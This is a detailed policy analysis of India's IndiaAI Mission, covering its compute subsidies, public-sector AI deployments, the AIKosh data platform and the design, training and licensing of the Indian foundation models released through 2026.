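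A small share of the chips is not enough to train a large model. The Ministry of Finance's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its annual economic survey, says that training advanced models needs ever more capital, computing, data and energy, which favours a small number of firms. If the subsidy were divided equally, each of the 304 approvals would get about Rs 4.2 crore, which at the 40 per cent rate would support a computing bill of Rs 10.5 crore. Dileep Gupta estimated that training a model of just 10 billion parameters would cost Rs 15 crore to Rs 20 crore, and Sarvam's bill was Rs 246.71 crore.

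That is a good defence of large awards to model builders, but it does not justify giving researchers so little. The government could double the researchers' Rs 10 crore for less than 1 per cent of what the model builders received. Most of the GPUs in the pool were idle at the last count, so the model builders were not using up all the chips. Researchers are more likely to have received so little because of short leases, slow approvals and having to pay 60 per cent of the bill themselves.

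The Mission's original plan is also evidence against the criticism that it favours a few chosen companies, since Startup Financing was supposed to reach 1,050. The problem was the timetable, because MeitY's target for 2025-26, the second of five years, was to support only 100.

The brokerage Bernstein makes almost the opposite complaint, saying in Outlook Business' *Explained* that the government's money is "spread thinly across a handful of startups" and barely registers globally. The subsidy is indeed small. The Rs 1,058 crore for all the foundation-model builders is about $109 million, less than half of what Sarvam alone raised from private investors in the first part of its 2026 round. Bernstein's criticism is the more serious one if the goal is to match the leading American models, because the Mission has concentrated its subsidy on a few companies and still given them far too little.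 But Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan have the better argument if the goal is a broad domestic industry.

Private investment also complicates what the government can ask of companies in return for its support. When Sarvam began offering Chinese models, the government denied that the Mission's support had been misused, and the company said its commercial platform ran on privately funded GPUs, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

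### A second phase and the Rs 20,000 crore fund

Two separate proposals share the figure of Rs 20,000 crore. The older one, from September 2025, was to roughly double the Mission's own outlay over five years, according to HDFC Sky's *Govt plans to double IndiaAI Mission corpus to Rs 20000 crore* (2025). Officials wanted the extra money for GPUs and more model builders. One official said the government would add the money in blocks, and another said it had not settled the amount or the dates.

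In January 2026 Vaishnaw promised a second edition of the Mission with more funding and said that the first phase would finish in "another five to six months", according to Athrady's *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*. The next month Vaishnaw said that Mission 2.0 would put more effort into research and into getting small businesses to use AI, as TelecomLive reported in *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026). But the budget announced that month cut the Mission's allocation to half the amount first budgeted the previous year and had no separate line for a second phase. A larger allocation would make little difference while the Mission spends so little of its current one.

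The newer proposal is for a National Frontier AI and Compute Fund of Rs 20,000 crore, nearly twice the Mission's outlay. In late September 2026 K.B.S. Sidhu, a retired civil servant, asked the central government to guarantee Punjab a share of the fund for work on farming, water management and Punjabi-language models, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran. The fund is not among the schemes in MeitY's original 2026-27 budget, so the ministry would need a supplementary grant or an allocation in a later budget before spending any of the money.

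## Official output figures: prototypes, public-sector deployments and datasets

The Mission's 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions come from competitions in which startups and research teams build AI tools for public bodies. Vaishnaw gave both numbers to the Lok Sabha on 22 July 2026, and the junior electronics and IT minister, Jitin Prasada, repeated them on 6 August. Neither minister defined a prototype or a deployment. Vaishnaw put the number of competitions at 12, while Prasada put it at 11.

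It is unclear whether all 20 tools were running. ANI's report of the first reply, *IndiaAI Mission*, refers to the "deployment of 20 AI-based solutions". Its report of the second, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, describes them as "being deployed across public sector institutions", which could mean the work was unfinished. By late October, EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) described all 20 as in use.

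### Where the 20 came from

Prasada gave Parliament more detail in a reply on 29 July, which ANI reported in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* reposts a government release that gives the same figures and covers each of the 11 competitions.

| Competition | Public partner | Position in July 2026 |
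|---|---|---|
| Innovation Challenge (health, farming, governance, learning disabilities, climate) | ministries, states, state-owned companies | 30 solutions shortlisted for pilots; 5 teams chosen for national deployment, with pilots under way |
| CyberGuard | Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre | 1 solution integrated with the centre's systems |
| Face authentication | Union Public Service Commission (UPSC) | 2 teams chosen; deployment begun |
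| Document processing | UPSC | 2 teams; deployment under way |
| Health-insurance claims | National Health Authority | several prototypes and pilots |
| Cancer care | National Cancer Grid | leading teams in ethical review |
| Mineral targeting | Geological Survey of India | no result given |
| Financial reporting | National Financial Reporting Authority | no result given |
| Drug regulation | Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation | prototypes planned |
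| Traditional medicine and small business | Ayush and small-business ministries | first-stage judging |
| State governance | Government of Andhra Pradesh | first-stage judging |

Ten of the 20 deployments can be traced this way: five from the Innovation Challenge, one from CyberGuard and four at UPSC. The release does not name the companies. Only CyberGuard's cybercrime tool was clearly in place, while the other nine were in pilots or partly installed. In a separate statement carried by FintechBizNews, the government counted 10 startups picked from the competitions to scale up, probably the same ten. The other ten deployments most likely include the health-insurance pilots, for which the release gives no number, and some of the Innovation Challenge's 30 pilots.

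Those 30 are almost certainly the "30 AI applications" that officials had been reporting as approved since July 2025, and that *From cybersecurity to cancer care* (Bose, 2025) reported again that December. If so, nearly half of the 62 prototypes came from a single competition. A year after approval, five of the 30 had been chosen for national deployment, and those five were still in pilots.

A third figure, 762, often appears beside these two. It is the number of problems that ministries and departments said AI might help them with, when the Cabinet Secretariat asked them after the February 2026 summit. The responses came from 62 ministries and departments (the match with the 62 prototypes is a coincidence). As EconoTimes points out, the government has set no date for acting on the list and has not matched it to the existing tools.

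### Cybercrime, examinations and health

Indians report online fraud and other digital offences on the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal. The CyberGuard tool sorts these complaints by type of crime and looks for emerging patterns. Staff at the coordination centre use the tool and would otherwise have to sort more complaints by hand. The government has not reported how many complaints the tool has handled or how often it misclassifies them.

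UPSC, which recruits India's senior civil servants, is the largest known customer, with four of the ten traceable tools. Two of them compare faces to find people who have registered more than once and to check a candidate's photograph against many others. The other two extract and check information from complicated documents in several languages. A wrong match could put an honest candidate under suspicion, so the rate of false matches matters as much as the number of impostors caught, but the government has published neither figure.

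In health, the most advanced work is on the public insurance scheme PM-JAY, where the tools help decide whether to pay hospitals' claims. The cancer competition drew 299 proposals, according to Lokmat Times, and offers grants and access to clinical settings for testing. Its leading teams were still waiting for ethical approval in July 2026, so presumably none of their tools are among the 20. The delay is reasonable, because a cancer-screening tool should pass ethical review before anyone relies on it.

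One of the five national teams works on farming, but the release does not describe its product.

### Which models the tools use

The government has not said which models the 20 tools run on. A tool that uses a Mission-funded model could replace an American one directly, but one that sends its requests to an American model adds to India's reliance, even if an Indian startup built everything else.

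Face-matching and mineral-prospecting tools normally use specialised models trained on photographs or geological surveys. A chatbot from OpenAI or Sarvam would not suit either task. Successes in these fields are useful to the state but do little to reduce reliance on language models built abroad.

By contrast, a general language model can sort complaints, read documents and summarise regulatory files. The dates suggest that the early tools for these tasks did not start out on Mission-funded models. The government had approved the 30 applications by July 2025, seven months before it launched models from Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket at the Delhi summit. The teams may have switched since. But without a published list of tools and models, the 20 deployments cannot count as evidence that India relies less on American AI.

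### AIKosh: what it holds and how it works

Organisations have contributed census tables, satellite images, speech recordings and other data to AIKosh. It also has an online workspace where users can write and test code.

The contributor decides who can see and download each item. Any registered user can download an open dataset. Everyone can see a restricted dataset, but users need the contributor's consent to download it. Only the contributor can see a private dataset. The contributor also chooses the licence, according to AIKosh's *Terms of Use*. Individuals can upload only through a registered organisation, and Prisha Sachdeva criticises this rule in *Accessing AI Data* for shutting out freelance data scientists.

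The dataset collection has grown quickly. The figures below are official counts, except those for August 2026, which Prisha Sachdeva took from the site. The number of datasets at launch comes from The Hindu's *Government launches data platform for Indian AI models* (2025), the number a few months later from SiliconIndia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*, and the mid-2026 number from AIKosh's *Bring India's national AI infrastructure to your campus*.

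| Date | Datasets | Models | Registered users | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (launch) | 316 | over 80 | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | over 890 | 208 | 6,000 | 13,000 |
| December 2025 | 5,722 | 251 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | over 12,056 | 306 | – | – |
| 2 August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 | 26,951 | 55,706 |

The number of datasets on AIKosh rose almost sixteenfold in about a year, but use of the site grew much more slowly. Total downloads per dataset fell from about 15 in mid-2025 to 4 in August 2026, and the average registered user had downloaded about two items. MeitY never set a target for AIKosh, so there is no official standard for judging either figure.

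### How much is in Indian languages, and how good is it?

At launch, most of the 316 datasets were for building or checking translation tools for Indian languages. Later official totals cover 20 sectors and do not count language data separately, so the current share is unknown. It may well have fallen, given how much census, satellite and other administrative data the site now holds.

The datasets also vary enormously in size. The Indian Institute of Technology Bombay digitised 30 ancient textbooks for the site, producing about 218,000 sentences and 1.5 million words, according to Digital Watch's *IIT Bombay and BharatGen lead AI push with cultural datasets*. This text is valuable to scholars and to anyone building a tool for classical texts, but it is only about as long as 15 novels, and developers train large language models on trillions of words.

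Speech data is also scarce. Bhasha Daan, a campaign that asks the public to donate voice recordings to the government's Bhashini translation programme, had gathered fewer than 80,000 usable samples, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026). The Centre, a research group at the Indian Institute of Science whose project had support from Amazon Web Services, recommends lasting incentives and more work with communities.

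*Shrutilipi (AI4Bharat)*, one of the most substantial speech collections on AIKosh, has more than 6,400 hours of transcribed All India Radio news bulletins in 12 languages. It partly achieves what Sahdev wanted done with the broadcaster's archive. In August 2026, its page showed 81 views, one download and a file size of zero, which suggests that AIKosh lists the dataset but the audio is stored elsewhere. *IndicVoices*, another large speech collection on AIKosh, also has a listed file size of zero. For datasets like these, the download count is a poor measure of how much developers use them.

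The ten datasets that the site displays alongside Shrutilipi had between 3 and 36 downloads each. Three came from Facebook's Indian subsidiary. Another was LJSpeech, a well-known set of recordings of an American woman reading English books aloud. These ten are not a representative sample, but they show that the national repository is not limited to Indian or new material.

The site's rules on quality are loose. According to AIKosh's user guidance, administrators at the contributor's organisation and at AIKosh must verify uploads. Yet under its terms of use, AIKosh "does not actively pre-screen Content" and does not guarantee that data is accurate or that its licence is valid. The administrators most likely check who is uploading and leave the contributor responsible for the contents. A startup training a commercial model would therefore have to check the data for errors and confirm its ownership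 itself.

Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at the statistics ministry, said in January 2026 that "Open data alone is not enough" without common standards and signals of quality (Business Today, *India's AI future depends on fixing data, not just building models*, 2026). Much of what the government publishes on its older open-data portal is in PDFs or poorly documented spreadsheets, which need cleaning before they can be used to train AI models. In August, Garg opened an AIKosh workshop on making data ready for AI (News On AIR, *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India's AI-ready data ecosystem*, 2026).

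### Did anyone train a released model on AIKosh data?

Prisha Sachdeva writes that Sarvam and BharatGen both used data from AIKosh, but gives no source. IMPRI's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025*, from the same policy institute, calls the site a primary data source for BharatGen. This is plausible, but Sarvam and IIT Bombay, which leads BharatGen, also contribute data to AIKosh. A company that trains on its own dataset and then uploads it has shared something useful, but AIKosh did not help it build the model.

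AIKosh lets contributors link a model to the datasets used to build it, but the platform does not verify these links. A developer's own account of its training data that named specific AIKosh datasets would be better evidence of their use.

Open licences also limit the advantage AIKosh can give Indian developers. Shrutilipi's licence lets anyone use the recordings, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. American companies can train on them on the same terms as Indian ones, which may give Indians better speech tools but leave them just as reliant on foreign suppliers.

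### Is adoption the real obstacle?

A growing number of commentators argue that India has enough ambition but its institutions are slow to put AI to work. *India's AI problem isn't ambition, it's absorption*, a Hindustan Times column by Kushal Sachdeva (2026), makes this argument.

*Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, makes the most detailed case that India is building computing capacity faster than it can use it. Rhodium finds that existing capacity is "severely underutilized" despite the subsidy, so it expects India's new data centres to serve mainly foreign customers. The idle GPUs in the Mission's pool fit this account, but the Mission's rental terms also keep them idle, so low use is a poor measure of how much Indian institutions want AI.

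International rankings give weaker support. Telecom Live's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* contrasts India's place in Stanford University's top three for AI activity with its 27th place in the consultancy Oxford Insights' government readiness index. The two rankings measure different things, and 27th in the world is not a poor result.

The competitions are better evidence because they show whether the same tools progressed from one stage to the next. Public bodies suggested problems and teams built prototypes, but after a year even the few selected prototypes were mostly in pilots. Adoption may be slow, or some prototypes may not have worked well enough. The government has not published the test results needed to distinguish between these explanations. AI projects stall in other countries too. A Carnegie Endowment podcast discussed why so many get stuck after an impressive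 demonstration, drawing on research into more than 1,000 projects in 25 countries.

The think-tank The Dialogue surveyed 308 people involved in Indian AI and found that the main constraints were shortages of skilled staff and usable data, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). The Mission plans 570 training labs in smaller cities to help with the staff shortage. By July 2026, 27 were open and had trained about 2,500 students.

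On balance, the adoption argument is right about the Mission's applications, which have progressed slowly after the prototype stage. It is less convincing about the foundation models, which have also been short of money, data and large blocks of GPUs. Faster adoption would not by itself make India less dependent, because a ministry that becomes good at using AI may buy more of it from American companies unless the government requires domestic models.

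### What the counts leave out

The total of 20 counts each tool once, whether one office tries it for a month or it handles every cybercrime complaint in the country. Indian Railways gives more informative figures for a system outside the Mission's count. The railway's acoustic sensors, which detect elephants near the track, covered 141 route kilometres in February 2026, and it had awarded contracts for another 981. These figures show the system's scale, though the number of elephants saved would be more informative still.

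To judge whether a tool helped, the government would need to compare results from before and after its introduction. For the cybercrime centre, it could compare the time from complaint to investigation, or the share of stolen money that police recover. For PM-JAY, it could compare the number of claims wrongly paid and wrongly refused.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the Mission. Public bodies might have bought similar software anyway, and some of AIKosh's contents were available long before the site launched. The research lab AI4Bharat released its Shrutilipi recordings in 2022, so listing them on AIKosh made them easier to find and added one to the national count, but gave developers no new data. The competitions would allow a fairer test, because the government could follow the teams that narrowly missed selection and see how many sold their tools to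 public bodies without its help.

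## Developers' documents: the foundation models released so far

By early December 2026, the Mission's teams had announced at least ten models, counting ZenteiQ's two Dhir models separately and the three sizes of Chariot-1's language model as one. The government has approved 20 proposals, 12 large and 8 small. It has described the 12 large ones sometimes as "language models" and sometimes as "multimodal models". The first description fits the releases better, because the largest models from Sarvam, BharatGen and Soket are all language models.

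In the table, B stands for billion and T for trillion. The figure in brackets is the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text.

| Developer and model | Announced | Parameters (active) | Type | Indian languages | Training data | Licence | From scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | February 2026 | 30B (2.4B) | text | 22 | 16T tokens | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| Sarvam-105B | February 2026 | 106B (10.3B) | text | 22 | 12T tokens | Apache 2.0 | yes |
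| BharatGen Param2 | February 2026 | 17B (2.4B) | text | 22 | – | open source | yes |
| Gnani speech-to-speech | February 2026 | – | speech | – | – | – | – |
| Avataar AI Varya | by November 2026 | – | video | – | – | – | – |
| Soket EKA-1 | November 2026 | 26.3B (3.6B) | text | 22 | 6.5T tokens | open weights | yes |
| ZenteiQ Dhir 2B and 5B | November 2026 | 2B and 5B | text | – | – | – | – |
| Chariot-1 LLM | November 2026 | 10.7B (4B) | text | 10 | – | – | yes |
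| Chariot-1 TTS | November 2026 | – | text-to-speech | 10 | – | – | yes |

Some of the ten models are small first versions of what the government approved, so releasing ten does not mean that half of the 20 proposals are finished.

| Team | Size planned in 2025 | Largest language model so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 120B | 106B |
| Soket | 120B | 26.3B |
| Gan AI (now apparently Chariot) | 70B | 10.7B |
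| BharatGen | up to 1,000B | 17B |

Only Sarvam has come close to its planned model size, and sources disagree about what that size was. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* gives the approved size as 70 billion parameters, while the ministry's figure was 120 billion. Size is only a rough guide to quality, since a small model with more and better training data can beat a larger one. But the teams used these plans to request public computing, and most have so far delivered much smaller models.

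### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket and Chariot all chose a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides part of a layer into many small networks, the "experts", and runs only a few of them for each token.

Sarvam-30B has 128 experts to choose from, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30B* (2026), the model's page on AIKosh. When a token reaches an expert layer, a small component called the router scores every expert for that token. The model runs the six with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that processes every token, and combines their results. The six may be different for the next token. The router learns during training how to divide tokens among the experts, so nobody assigns experts to subjects such as law or Hindi.

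Sarvam-30B uses 2.4 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, or 8 per cent. Sarvam-105B uses about 10 per cent, and Soket's EKA-1 and BharatGen's Param2 each use about 14 per cent. These shares are higher than six experts out of 128 would suggest, because the parts of the network outside the experts run for every token.

The design reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert might be needed next and the server has to keep all of them loaded. Sarvam-30B's file is 59.92 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter, which fits on one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the same precision, Sarvam-105B takes up about 212 gigabytes and needs at least three H100s. Sarvam AI also offers a version that stores each parameter in one byte and so takes half as much memory.

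### Sarvam's two language models

Sarvam AI launched its 30B and 105B models at the Delhi summit on 18 February 2026 and put the weights on AIKosh about two weeks later. Its fullest account of the models, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, describes three stages of training.

In pre-training, the models learned to predict text from the web, computer code, mathematics, specialist writing and material in several languages. Sarvam also generated synthetic (machine-written) text for every category. It trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens and the larger one on 12 trillion. Sarvam then used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models on good answers to selected prompts, including some about risks specific to India. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. For mathematics and code, the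 program could check whether the answer was right, and for other tasks it graded the answer against a list of criteria.

Sarvam-30B runs Samvaad, Sarvam's platform for automated conversations, which has to reply to callers quickly. Sarvam-105B runs Indus, the company's AI assistant. Business Today (2026) reported that the smaller model can take in 32,000 tokens at once and the larger one 128,000, enough for a long book in English.

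Sarvam built its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) for all 22 "scheduled" languages, the ones listed in India's Constitution, and tested its models in all of them. But the company writes that a substantial part of its multilingual training went to the ten most spoken. The models can read and write Santali or Manipuri, but probably less well than Hindi or Tamil.

Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying Sarvam. The company calls them open source, though it has released the weights but not the training data needed to rebuild the models. The weights matter most to an Indian ministry worried about access, because they let it run its own copy whatever happens to Sarvam.

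PIB puts the Mission's financial and computing support for Sarvam at Rs 246.72 crore. That is the company's entire computing cost rather than 40 per cent of it, which makes it more likely that the government covered the full cost in return for Sarvam's debentures.

### BharatGen, Gnani and the Varya video model

PARAM-1, the first of BharatGen's Param language models, had 2.9 billion parameters and worked in Hindi and English. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a technical paper on a Tamil model, describes PARAM-1's successor, Param2, as a mixture of experts that covers all 22 scheduled languages and can call tools, such as software that runs searches or calculations. Param2 uses as many parameters per token as Sarvam-30B but has little more than half as many in total.

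Much less is public about the speech and video models. In July, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was supporting a speech-to-speech model from Gnani and a video generator from Avataar AI, as ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission*. A speech-to-speech model takes in spoken words and answers aloud. In 2025, Gnani planned a 14-billion-parameter speech model, and it is unclear whether the model it has shown is that one or an earlier step.

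Business Standard listed a video model called Varya among the Mission's releases on 9 November, without naming its developer. Avataar AI is the only one of the 12 teams with a video model in Vaishnaw's list, so Varya is almost certainly Avataar's.

### EKA-1: the best-documented model

The government released Soket's EKA-1 and ZenteiQ's Dhir models together at the start of November. Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026) reported on the open-weights version of EKA-1 a month later and called it the first model in Soket's Project EKA.

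Soket AI has been unusually open about how it built its model. The *EKA-1 Technical Report* describes a design for long tasks, such as repairing a large program or working through a problem with many steps. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. These models have to store a record of every earlier token, so as the text gets longer, they use more memory and take more time to produce each new token.

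Only 6 of EKA-1's 52 layers use attention. Another 23 are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of the text that doesn't grow with its length. The remaining 23 hold the experts. The model's working record for 64,000 tokens of text takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte. In Soket's own speed tests, EKA-1 produced long answers about three times as fast as Sarvam-30B when serving 100 requests at once.

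Soket collected 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing, books and synthetic text, and trained on 6.5 trillion of them. The collection covers 39 human languages and 100 programming languages. AIKosh describes EKA-1 as working in more than 100 languages, which makes sense only if programming languages are included.

EKA-1's final training run took about 7.94 lakh (794,000) GPU hours, or 37 days on a cluster of 896 H100s. That is about 20 times the average award on the Mission's portal. At the lowest bid of Rs 153 per GPU hour, the run would cost about Rs 12 crore. The software entrepreneur Dileep Gupta's estimate was higher, at Rs 15 crore to Rs 20 crore, for a model of only 10 billion parameters. Much of the difference comes from EKA-1's mixture-of-experts design, which trains only 3.6 billion parameters on any one token. The Rs 12 crore figure also excludes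 failed runs, experiments and salaries.

Soket's numbers make it possible to estimate what Sarvam needed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token:

- EKA-1: 6 × 3.6 billion × 6.5 trillion = about 1.4 × 10²³ operations
- Sarvam-30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion = about 2.3 × 10²³
- Sarvam-105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion = about 7.4 × 10²³

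Sarvam's two models together took about seven times as much computation to train as EKA-1. If Sarvam used its chips as efficiently as Soket, training them took around 55 lakh GPU hours, less than a third of the 177 lakh that its six-month lease provided. The rest probably went on experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and speech models. This rough estimate suggests that a shortage of chips was not what limited Sarvam to a 105-billion-parameter model.

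The government launched EKA-1 before Soket had finished training it. Soket had completed supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and planned to finish both before publishing safety results and tests of the model as an agent (carrying out multi-step tasks with tools). Abhishek Upperwal, Soket's chief executive, nonetheless presented it as a model for banking and cybersecurity, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026).

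### Dhir: small models for offline use

ZenteiQ made Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B to answer questions using a user's own documents, without an internet connection. The government suggests using them in defence, industry, education and public offices with poor connectivity. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) reported that the Dhir models and EKA-1 can run "air-gapped", on machines with no link to outside networks.

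ZenteiQ's chief executive, Sashikumar, said that Dhir 5B and Dhir 2B can run on phones and keep users' data on the device. Their sizes suit that use. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression for phones, the 5B model needs about 2.5 gigabytes and the 2B model about 1 gigabyte.

A model that runs on a soldier's phone offers more assured access than any service over the internet, foreign or Indian. Officials called the models "indigenous", but the launch statement, as IANS reported it, included no information about their training data or licence, or about whether ZenteiQ had trained them from scratch.

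### Chariot-1, and which company made it

Of the Mission's first four teams, Gan AI is the most likely to have become Chariot, because it was assigned a text-to-speech model. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* names the other three as Sarvam, Gnani and Soket, all of which still use their old names.

The founders also link Chariot to Gan AI. Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, names them as Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan, and Bhooshan also founded Gan AI. Faisal dates Chariot's founding to 2026, so the government could not have picked it in 2025. Either Gan AI changed its name or its place in the Mission passed to a new company with the same founder. The official cited by Business Standard still used the name Gan AI less than three weeks before the launch on 26 November.

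The Chariot-1 language model comes in sizes of 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters, for data centres, laptops and phones. Chariot trained all three in one run, using a method it calls Nested Training, and reports that this was 62 per cent faster than training them separately. A language model normally chooses the next token by calculating a score for every token it knows, often hundreds of thousands. Chariot also split the model's vocabulary into 11 groups so that it scores only the group it needs, which the company says made training 38 per cent faster.

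The companion text-to-speech model supports English and ten Indian languages. A month earlier, Chariot had announced a model that transcribes live speech, according to Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026).

It is less clear how much of Chariot-1 people can download from AIKosh, the national repository. AIKosh lists the language model's file at 1.1 gigabytes. The largest version would need about 21 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and more than 5 gigabytes even with heavy compression. The file might hold the smallest version, and Chariot may host the others elsewhere.

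### Why Indian languages cost more, and how tokenisers help

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, and the amount of computing also depends on the number of tokens. A tokeniser builds its vocabulary from common strings of letters in sample text. If most of the sample is English, "government" becomes a single token, while the Hindi or Tamil word for it breaks into several pieces, sometimes into single bytes. The same sentence then costs more in Tamil than in English, takes longer to generate and fills more of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

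Soket tried more than 200 tokenisers before choosing one. It reports that, on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, its tokeniser produces 69 per cent fewer tokens than that of Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, and 5 per cent fewer than Sarvam-105B's.

Suppose Qwen3's tokeniser would split a state office's letters in Indian languages into 1 million tokens. EKA-1's would produce 31 per cent as many, or 310,000. That is 5 per cent fewer than Sarvam-105B's, which would produce about 326,000 (310,000 ÷ 0.95). At an invented price of Rs 100 per million tokens for all three models, reading the letters would cost Rs 100 with Qwen3, Rs 33 with Sarvam-105B and Rs 31 with EKA-1. Real prices differ between models, so Qwen3 could still be the cheapest if its price per token were less than 31 per cent of EKA-1's.

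Using fewer tokens for Indian text also lets EKA-1 process more of it at once. The Indian text that fits within its 64,000-token limit would take about 206,000 tokens in Qwen3.

Soket made these measurements itself, but they are easy to check because the tokeniser is public. They also show that Sarvam already offered most of the advantage over Qwen3 nine months earlier.

Many Indian scripts write the same basic set of sounds with different characters, so a computer treats the "ka" of Hindi and the "ka" of Telugu as unrelated. Chariot's IndicShift takes a different approach, replacing 1,012 characters from 12 scripts with 350 shared letters. A model can then apply what it learns about a word in one language to similar words in another. Chariot reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, according to IANS's report of the launch, and a gain of 5 to 8 per cent in performance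 on Indian languages for the same computing. The token saving is a best case, although Faisal repeats it without the "up to".

A good tokeniser gives Indian developers a short-lived cost advantage. Anyone can use EKA-1's tokeniser and IndicShift, and a foreign company could train its next model with a similar tokeniser.

### What "from scratch" and "indigenous" cover

According to published accounts, Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket and Chariot trained their language models from scratch, so they own the weights outright and can set the licence.

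Sarvam went further at launch, saying that everything it had built was "from scratch, with no data dependency", Business Today reported. Its own technical account shows that this is overstated. Sarvam took fine-tuning prompts from open datasets, though it wrote the answers internally, and used other developers' open-source models to filter out reinforcement-learning tasks that were too easy or too hard. Sarvam also does not name the models that wrote its synthetic data. If any were foreign, some of what they had learned passed into Sarvam's models. Using outside data and models in these ways is normal in the industry, and it gives no foreign company the power to switch off Sarvam's models.

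The designs also draw heavily on foreign research. The Chinese developer DeepSeek invented the compressed form of attention used in Sarvam-105B and EKA-1. EKA-1 has the same number of layers of each kind as Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Nano, and both models select 6 experts out of 128. Soket seems to have started from Nvidia's published layout, but it changed the attention layers, the expert layers and the tokeniser, so it could not simply have copied Nvidia's weights. Soket acknowledges that other researchers had already studied each component and presents the combination as its contribution.

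Nvidia supplied software as well as chips. Nvidia writes in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA* that BharatGen used the company's NeMo tools for both main stages of Param2's training, and that Chariot was using them to build an 8-billion-parameter text-to-speech model. The Indian teams can keep using the software they already have, but Nvidia designs its tools for its own chips, so teams that depend on them will find it harder to switch suppliers.

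Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's founding director, said in Shaastra, the science magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, that India must control "the data, the architecture, the training process, and the values embedded in post-training". By this sensible definition, which leaves out chips, most of the Mission's large language models are Indian. They meet the earlier test of control for their weights but not for the hardware.

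Some of the developers' expertise also comes from abroad. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Chariot. In July 2026 Sarvam hired Devendra Chaplot, who had worked at Meta, the French company Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot* (2026). India gains when researchers bring skills back from the leading laboratories, and their experience abroad does not make the models any less Indian.

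### The dispute over Sarvam-M

The main argument about originality concerned Sarvam-M, a May 2025 model with 23.6 billion parameters that builds on Mistral Small, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. According to Build Fast with AI (2026), critics called Sarvam-M a foreign model presented as Indian.

Sarvam had not hidden the model's origins. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* says that the company was exploring further training of "an open pre-trained model", and the model's AIKosh page names Mistral Small. The critics had correctly identified the model, but any who thought Sarvam had passed it off as something else were wrong. They had more reason to object to this work being described as a step towards a "sovereign" AI ecosystem, since adapting a foreign model does not show that a team can build its own.

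Sarvam responded by releasing the 30B and 105B models. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, drew the same distinction and described the new pair as India's largest models pre-trained from scratch. The public weights are better evidence of this than any description, because researchers can compare them with those of earlier models and look for signs of copying.

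The 329 models on AIKosh, the national repository, include foreign models and adaptations of them, so a listing there does not prove that a model originated in India. The repository hosts models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Chandorkar Technologies, which is not among the Mission's 12 teams, offers a "sovereign Indian language model" there that uses the design of the Chinese model Qwen 3.5.

Soket's listing there is more useful to other developers. Soket uploaded 458 gigabytes of text in Indian languages and English, which it had gathered with partners such as the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar for its planned 120-billion-parameter model. AIKosh's *EKA Pretraining Indic Corpus v1* (2025) describes the licence as open source, but the licence forbids commercial use. University researchers can therefore train on the text, but startups can't use it for models they want to sell.

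### What is still to come

An official quoted by Business Standard expected five teams to release language models within 12 to 15 months. One of them, Gan AI, seems to have delivered early with Chariot-1. The other four, Gnani, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI, should release theirs between November 2027 and February 2028, at most 16 months before the Mission's five years end in March 2029. Those models will also have to compete with the foreign models of 2028.

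The official did not mention Genloop or NeuroDX. AIKosh lists PRATIBHA-2, a model for recordings of electrical activity in the brain, from Intellihealth World. The model is probably NeuroDX's, since lists of the winners in 2025 gave Intellihealth as NeuroDX's other name. It is 354 megabytes, far smaller than the language models.

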